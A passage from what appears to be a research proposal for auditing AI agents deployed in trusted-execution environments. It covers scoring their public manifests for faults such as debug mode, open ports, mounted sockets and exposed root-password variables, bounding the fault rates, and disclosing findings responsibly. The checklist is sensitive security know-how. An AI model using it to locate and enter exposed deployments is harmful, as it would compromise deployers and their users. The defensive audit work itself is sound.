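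A script could score much of the evidence by checking the debug field, comparing the operating system with known production images, and searching the manifest for public logs, image tags, open ports, mounted sockets and variables such as `DSTACK_ROOT_PASSWORD`. On EigenCompute, it could read the image digest and any variable whose name ends in `_PUBLIC`, which EigenCloud shows to users.

Other questions require someone to read the code, such as whether an open port leads to a harmless status page or whether the agent replaces the passwords it was given. Reading the code of 100 agents would take about 42 hours at the pace of Niu and colleagues. Coding agents could do a first pass by following dstack-webhost's audit instructions. The researchers could measure the coding agents' mistakes by testing them on applications with known faults.

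Each agent would get one of three results for each fault: shown, ruled out or unclear. If *s* agents out of *n* have a fault and *u* are unclear, the rate for the sample is between two limits:

`s / n  ≤  rate  ≤  (s + u) / n`

Leaving out the unclear agents to get a single figure would mean assuming that deployers who hide their manifests make these mistakes as often as those who publish them.

The sample wouldn't have to be large. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen agents had a fault and every result was clear, the 95% margin of error would be about 8.5 percentage points. If none of the 100 had it, the true rate would probably be below 3%. Both ranges would be wider if many agents came from the same developers or templates, because a mistake in one would often recur in the others. For example, six builders made 12 of EigenCloud's 15 demos, two each.

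The researchers should score every approved version of an agent, since an earlier version may have leaked keys that still work. They should not log in to anything they find open, because the manifest is enough to show that a root terminal exists. They should also give the deployer time to close it before naming the agent in their results.
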